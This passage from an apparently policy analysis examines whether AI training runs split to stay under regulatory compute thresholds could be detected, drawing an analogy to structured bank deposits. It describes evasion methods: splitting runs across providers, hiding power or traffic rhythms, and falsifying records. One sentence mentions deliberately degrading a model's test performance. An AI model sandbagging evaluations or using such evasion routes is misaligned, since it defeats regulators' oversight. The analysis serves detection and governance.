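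Progress in training methods has the opposite effect. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations might take 3.7 × 10²⁴. If a regulator lowered the threshold to match, the speed limit would be equivalent to only about 40 H100s. Erben and colleagues would avoid this by setting the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than a fixed level of ability.

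### Knowing who the customer is

Adding up a customer's workloads requires knowing which accounts belong to that customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud providers to find this out, as banks must for their customers. Providers would verify a company's registration, directors and ultimate owners, ask how it planned to use the chips, and report customers who matched a government list of high-risk features.

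These checks would apply only near or above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of it. With a threshold of 10²⁶, if all twenty parts in the example ran in one account, the provider would get the first warning after the tenth part and the second after the sixteenth. If four providers each hosted five parts, each would see only 25 percent of the threshold and get no warning.

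Egan and Heim recognised that customers might split training runs to stay below a compute threshold, and compared this to structuring bank deposits. They expected providers to look for one company posing as several customers, which many probably already do to enforce their terms of service. They also proposed that providers share information to detect customers who split runs across several providers.

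American competition law might restrict such sharing between rivals. Egan and Heim noted that the government had accepted the sharing of information on cybersecurity threats, and recommended official guidance or a new law to settle the matter. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify their common customers without revealing the others. The method would help only if a customer used the same identity at both companies, or if both had traced its accounts to the same owner.

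Heim and colleagues agree that a provider can fairly easily detect a run split among its own data centres, but that runs split among providers are much harder to detect. They add that if training runs keep growing, evaders will need more providers for each run, which will make the information harder to combine.

Privacy is another obstacle. Cloud providers promise confidentiality in their contracts, and some offer encryption that prevents them from seeing what a customer is doing. In the United States, a provider that monitored customers' data only because the government wanted it to might count as a government agent, according to *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal. Constitutional limits on government searches could then apply to it. Records of chip hours are probably easier to defend, since providers need them for billing anyway.

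About 75 percent of data centres are also outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the EU would need other governments' help to collect this information or would have to enforce its law beyond its borders. They suggest that developers could volunteer cloud records to show that they had complied. This would make honest developers easier to check, but someone splitting a run would have little reason to take part.

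Some of the largest developers own their data centres and don't buy computing power from a provider. Egan and Heim left open whether their scheme should cover these developers. Erben and colleagues warn that a provider's records are less useful as an independent check if the provider and the developer belong to the same company.

Even a well-designed rule needs enforcement. Egan and Heim point out that banks often ignored the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which reporting rose sharply. Two years after Egan and Heim's proposal, Kryś, Sharma and Egan concluded in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that work on customer identification and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with compute structuring.

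### Telling training from other work

Inspectors would have less to do if providers could tell which flagged workloads were training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that Seferis and Fist's defence "collapses" if customers can disguise training well enough to fool the provider.

This is slightly overstated. Their first algorithm flags large workloads by size and speed, so it would still put a disguised run in the "potentially training" group. But that group would also include every large simulation and busy chatbot service. Without a reliable way to tell the training runs apart, someone would have to inspect every workload in the group or decide which customers to believe.

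Electricity use may help reveal training, because training repeats the same cycle of calculations and a data centre's power draw rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting this pattern with a power meter at the site. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of other workloads.

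They then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, hiding the rhythm this way also meant the developer needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get an equally good model.

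These results are encouraging, and the tests included an operator who was trying to evade detection, which many tests of bank software do not. But the data came from a simulated data centre, where the researchers decided what ordinary activity looked like. The method would also show an inspector only that training was happening at one site, not whether several sites were training the same model.

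Seferis and Fist, by contrast, did not run either algorithm on real or simulated workloads, and they acknowledge that the public records of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training. They infer from the five assumptions that detection is "likely feasible", but this inference does not show how many split runs the system would miss.

### Training across distant sites

Seferis and Fist write that their method would fail if a run were split among sites that exchange almost no data. The second algorithm would then have no basis for adding the sites' workloads together. In ordinary training, the copies of a model exchange updates about as large as the model itself after every step. By 2024, researchers had reduced this traffic by a factor of about 500 in experiments with small models.

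Seferis and Fist gave three reasons to think they could still detect such a run. A frontier model is so large that even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be noticeable. The exchanges would happen at regular intervals. The experiments had used models of no more than about a billion parameters, so the technique might not work at frontier scale.

All three reasons have become weaker. The published experiments have grown quickly:

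| Largest models trained this way | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Experiments that Seferis and Fist considered | Up to 1 billion |
| Startups' models by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues | About 10 billion |
| Largest published run by May 2026, according to Rahman | 72.7 billion |

The last of these took 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about 5 percent of the EU's threshold and half a percent of California's, so no published run of this type has come close to either.

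Traffic between sites is also less suspicious than it used to be. Seferis and Fist say a training run should normally exchange no data with the outside world, so any exchange would be a useful warning. But Kryś and colleagues report that leading developers have already trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, across several data centres because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. A provider would have to distinguish these openly coordinated runs from hidden ones. Kryś and colleagues also think developers could probably disguise the regular timing of the traffic.

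Rahman concludes from a simulation that distributed training could exceed every existing compute threshold without using any site large enough to attract a regulator's attention, though it would cost more than ordinary training. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters to models many times larger. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ operations very uncertain.

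Some critics see this as a reason to give up on compute thresholds. In 2024, Ball argued that a customer-identification rule with a published threshold would give "precise instructions" to anyone who wanted to avoid it, though he said it was not obvious that splitting a frontier run among many sites would ever work. More broadly, he argued that thresholds become outdated anyway, because chips get cheaper and small models soon match the abilities of earlier large ones.

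Mueller makes a more sweeping objection. He regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing, and argues that governing it would require control over all such infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes his view as the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

The critics are right that a compute threshold is less effective if nobody can add up the parts of a split training run. Mueller's conclusion is harder to accept, because training a large model still takes a great many specialised chips, wherever they are. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods change how developers can arrange their chips but don't reduce the number they need. If anything, they need more, because training across distant sites is less efficient.

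Regulators could therefore track chips instead of workloads. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, studies how governments could enforce a pause in AI development. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes that governments locate and track most existing AI chips from the start of a pause, so that few would be available for a secret project. It also proposes that they protect and reward people who report such a project, since a large hidden network would need technicians at many sites, any of whom might talk. MIRI designed these measures for a treaty that does not exist, and they would require far more international cooperation than any current law does.

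### Checking the finished model

EU regulators have another possible starting point, because the AI Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe. A regulator with a model in front of it can ask how much compute went into it, wherever the training took place. Erben and colleagues reviewed ways to check the answer, and some of them do not depend on seeing the whole run at one provider:

| Check | Would it work for a run split among providers? |
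|---|---|
| Compare estimates based on the hardware with estimates based on the model's size and data | Yes, if the developer's documents are honest |
| Ask cloud providers about the type and size of a customer's workloads | Only if the regulator combines their records |
| Map large groups of chips from public reports, chip sales and satellite images | Only if the separate sites are large enough to notice |
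| Estimate compute from the model's performance on tests | Yes, but roughly |
| Protect employees who report violations | Yes, if someone who knows comes forward |
| Record activity on the chips themselves | Yes, but the technology is not ready |

The first check calculates training compute from a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. If a developer's documents listed 800 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens, an auditor would calculate about 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how many data centres were used. Erben and colleagues would treat two estimates that differed by more than a factor of ten as evidence that something was wrong. The Commission can already demand the necessary documents, but it would still have trouble with a developer who falsified all of them consistently.

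Test results are harder to falsify, though a developer can make a model perform badly on purpose. A high score could mean that the developer hid some compute or that it found a better training method. If training efficiency triples each year, a two-year-old estimate of the compute needed to reach a given score could be nine times too high. A surprisingly good model would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but it would be weak evidence of under-reporting.

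None of these checks would find a model that its developer kept secret or used only internally, unless an employee reported it. For models on the market, splitting a run may gain the developer less than it seems. Replying to the researcher Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds, Erben and colleagues point out that the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk for its abilities and impact even if its training compute was below 10²⁵.

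## How far the deposit evidence carries over to training runs

Researchers can look for split deposits among millions of transactions, but only a few dozen known AI models have used enough compute to come near a legal threshold. That is too few for most of the statistical methods used on deposits and trades. Other differences help the regulator. A training run is much harder to split than cash, and few companies own enough chips to run the parts.

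### How many runs a test would need

Suppose an analyst expects n observations just below a threshold if nobody responds to it. Chance will move the actual count up or down by roughly √n. When n is large, chance produces a count above

n + 1.645 × √n

less than about 5 percent of the time. For an expected count of 100 or fewer, the table uses exact probabilities from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events.

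| Expected just below the threshold | Count needed to make chance unlikely | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,165 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,053 | 5% |
| 100 | 118 | 18% |
| 20 | 29 | 45% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 300% |

An analyst who expected 10,000 deposits could detect a very slight response to the rule, but one who expected five training runs would need to see at least ten to detect any response. Even if evasion doubled the average from five to ten, the count would reach ten only 54 percent of the time.

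The real numbers are smaller still. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models, released up to about mid-2025, that it believes used at least 10²⁵ operations. It gives an estimate for 25 of them:

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 4 |
| More than 10²⁶ | 2 |
| No figure | 8 |

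For a threshold of 10²⁶, the equivalent of the $9,000–$10,000 band runs from 9 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. No model on the list falls in that band, and the closest is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10²⁵. But if the 23 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the band would hold only about one, so finding none isn't evidence for or against bunching.

The list is even less useful at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, because it starts there. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, which is the opposite of bunching below it. To judge whether six is a lot, an analyst would need a similar count of models just below the threshold. Epoch AI mentions 22 models that it thinks are below 10²⁵, but it cannot confidently rule out that they are above it.

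Epoch AI made the list to count large models, not to test for bunching. New models would make that test easier, but only slowly. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. The forecast leaves out any effect of regulation on these numbers. Even if there were eventually 100 models in each factor of ten of compute around the threshold, the band just below 10²⁶ would hold about five.

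A before-and-after comparison, the best kind of evidence in the Delhi and American bank studies, would also be difficult. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4.6 each year. That is two-thirds of the distance from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ on a logarithmic scale, so the number of models near a threshold would change quickly even if the law had no effect.

The release date of Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is also weak evidence that the 10²⁶ threshold in the American executive order influenced developers. Grok-3 was the first model on Epoch AI's list to exceed 10²⁶, and it came out in February 2025, a month after the order ended. But it took about 100 days to train, so xAI must have started while the order was still in force.

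Population statistics are far harder to apply to training runs than to deposits because there are so few runs. But with such small numbers, a regulator could ask about every large model individually. FinCEN could hardly do that with the 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) it received in fiscal 2025.

### Estimates that can be wrong by a factor of three

A bank knows the exact size of a deposit, but outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a training run used. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives three grades of confidence, each with a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The range extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". A confident estimate of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a range of 3 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁶.

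Errors of this size would hide even extreme bunching. If twenty developers all stopped training at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under 10²⁶, only about one of the twenty outside estimates would fall between 9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and about nine would fall above the threshold. This assumes that the estimates are as accurate as Epoch AI's best grade and that their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Alvero's fuzzy bunching method worked well with noise of 4 percent in bank size, but it has not been shown to work with errors anywhere near this large.

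Whether a model falls above or below the EU threshold can easily depend on how Epoch AI estimates its compute. Inflection-2.5's developer said it had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10²⁵, because the model did better on tests than a predecessor known to have used that much. When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores alone. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵.

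What counts as an operation is also somewhat ambiguous, unlike the dollar amount of a cash deposit. An H100 chip can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI doesn't adjust for the difference. Two developers could therefore use the same chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

A regulator can get better figures by requiring developers to report them. But a database of the EU's notifications would omit models just below the threshold, where bunching would appear, in the same way that FinCEN's database of CTRs omits deposits of $9,500.

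### Why a run may be below the threshold

Companies have good commercial reasons to use less compute. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the Claude models' compute had typically been too high, and he attributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities to algorithmic progress.

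According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had earlier guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic in the first stage. Nesov now thinks some of them were probably below 10²⁶. A regulator who had trusted the earlier guess might have wrongly suspected Anthropic of hiding two-thirds of its compute.

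Outsiders cannot check Kaplan's statement, and a company hiding compute could say the same thing. But the statement is consistent with what Anthropic said before California's law took effect. In March 2025, the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (comment reproduced in Willison, 2025).

If public estimates do tend to be too high, they would put models that are actually just below a threshold above it. This is a worse problem for a bunching test than random noise, because collecting more models would not cancel it out.

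Developers also need their chips for other work. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have taken up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips to answer users' questions and run experiments. A run may therefore fall below a threshold because a smaller run was the better use of the hardware, just as a shopkeeper may deposit $8,000 because that is what was in the till.

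A run below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of evasion. Suppose that one developer in a hundred splits its runs, that every split run appears to be below 10²⁶, and that 60 percent of honest runs are below it too. Learning that a particular run is below the line raises the chance that its developer is splitting from 1 percent to

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.60) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percent. Banks have the same trouble with a single deposit of less than $10,000, but they can look for a series of them. The equivalent for AI would be a series of training stages, but honest developers may train in stages too. Nesov infers from the companies' published training curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue training their existing models. The pattern becomes evasion only if the developer leaves the earlier stages out of a total that the law requires it to count.

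The law also differs on deliberately staying below a threshold. The limousine owner in FinCEN's example committed a crime by taking $100 off each of two stacks of cash. A developer who ends a run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay outside California's law has legally trained a slightly smaller model. Even a clear, perfectly measured cluster below 10²⁶ might therefore contain no violations, which makes detection harder.

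### What it costs to split

Making a second cash deposit takes only a trip to another branch, so people split cash for minor reasons, such as avoiding a form, and most of the owners in the IRS seizure cases had apparently earned their money legally. Depositors can also split cash into almost any number of pieces, including many small ones far below the threshold.

Splitting a training run makes it slower or less efficient. If the stages run one after another, the developer can keep the same hardware, but the speed limit that Seferis and Fist proposed would apply, and it is meant to stretch the project to three years or more. By then, the largest runs would be nearly 100 times bigger at the growth rate in Epoch AI's forecast. If the pieces run at distant sites, they use the chips less efficiently, and engineers have to keep the copies of the model synchronized.

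If Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $30 million and used the 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates, a run of 10²⁶ operations at the same price per operation would cost roughly $90 million. If splitting that run made it 10 percent less efficient, the developer would waste about $9 million. California's penalties are limited to $1 million, so ignoring the law and paying the maximum would be cheaper than splitting the run to get around it. The EU's fines are much larger, but a developer that split a run to evade the rules would still face those fines if caught.

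Splitting a run makes more sense for a developer that has to hide that it is training at all, for instance because a government has banned runs of that size or barred the company from renting the chips. We should therefore expect few evaders under today's disclosure laws and more under a strict licence requirement or a ban, and the typical evader would have far more money and determination than the boat seller.

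Such a developer would probably use as few pieces as possible, because each one may need its own site, account and cover story. A run the size of Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, would need at least five pieces to keep each within 10²⁶, or 46 to keep each within 10²⁵. Five large pieces close to the limit fit the pattern that a bunching estimate measures, but they are too few to stand out. If the monitoring system's lower limits became public, the developer would try to keep each piece below those instead.

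A developer that splits a training run must also combine the pieces into one model, whereas $9,000 deposits at three banks can stay separate. Combining the pieces takes a team, whose members might keep records or talk to a regulator, while a person can split cash alone.

Training produces a finished model, so developers or regulators could also set limits on the model instead of on the arithmetic used to train it. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Splitting a run would not help a developer meet such a limit, because the loss depends on the model and not on how many sites trained it. But Kaplan points out that the measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn skills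 such as writing code. A developer could add ability there without moving closer to the limit.

The cost of splitting a training run should make detection easier overall, because it deters people with weak motives and forces the others to leave more traces than someone splitting cash deposits would.

### Who can see the pieces

Thousands of American banks report to one bureau, FinCEN, but each sees only its own customers. A regulator of training runs would deal with far fewer companies. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier run, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. So these partners already have records of how many chips two of the leading developers use and for how long.

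There is no such independent record when a developer trains in its own data centres, just as there would be none if a restaurant owned the bank where it deposited its takings. Even a provider that is a separate company might not be a strict observer, because losing one large AI developer could cost it far more than a bank loses when a restaurant closes its account.

Watching the best-known developers would also leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of about 16 million at the end of 2025, counted as the equivalent number of H100s. Google and Meta had many of the rest. A single hidden run would need only a tiny share. At 40 percent of an H100's full 16-bit speed, finishing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes

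10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000 chips

which is less than 0.2 percent of 16 million. For the EU's threshold, the number is about 2,900.

No agency like FinCEN currently collects reports of large workloads from providers, so outsiders have to rely on other sources. Epoch AI estimates the chips that five leading developers use, drawing on disclosures about electricity supply, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. These estimates combine research, training and answering users, so they cannot show whether a developer has split a particular training run.

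Split training runs could become easier to detect than structured cash deposits, because ten providers can share records more readily than thousands of banks can. Until someone requires the providers to share, detection is harder than it is for cash. A regulator that collected records of all large workloads would receive reports on the individual pieces of a split run. FinCEN has no equivalent for cash, because banks do not routinely report $9,000 deposits.

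### What a false alarm costs

When a bank's software flags an honest restaurant, an analyst checks some records and closes the alert, and the owner never hears about it. Even if the large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey had put all their spending on this kind of compliance into reviewing alerts, each alert would have cost only about $150. Banks can tolerate rules that are wrong most of the time because each false alert costs them so little.

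Inspecting a training run could cost thousands of times as much. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast puts the price of each H100, with its share of the servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000, so a cluster of 29,000 costs about $700 million to $1.4 billion. Epoch AI assumes that such hardware loses 36 percent of its value in a year. If inspectors halted a run, the developer would lose about $700,000 to $1.4 million in depreciation for every idle day, not counting the delay to its product. Inspectors might also see code and data that would be valuable to competitors.

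A regulator could inspect a run without stopping the chips, beginning with a desk review of details such as the parameter count, the amount of data and the provider's billing records. But this paperwork is easier to falsify than a running cluster, so a desk review is weakest against the determined evaders who are most likely to split a run.

Regulators would also learn slowly from their mistakes. U.S. Bank found its alert limits were too high by sampling activity just below them, and a bank can repeat this test every year with hundreds of customers. If inspectors examined 20 flagged training runs and found no evasion, the true rate of evasion among flagged runs could still be as high as 14 percent. They would also have no confirmed cases for training a detection model. False alarms make detection harder for training runs than for deposits, because each one costs more and inspectors get fewer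 chances to improve the rule that caused it.
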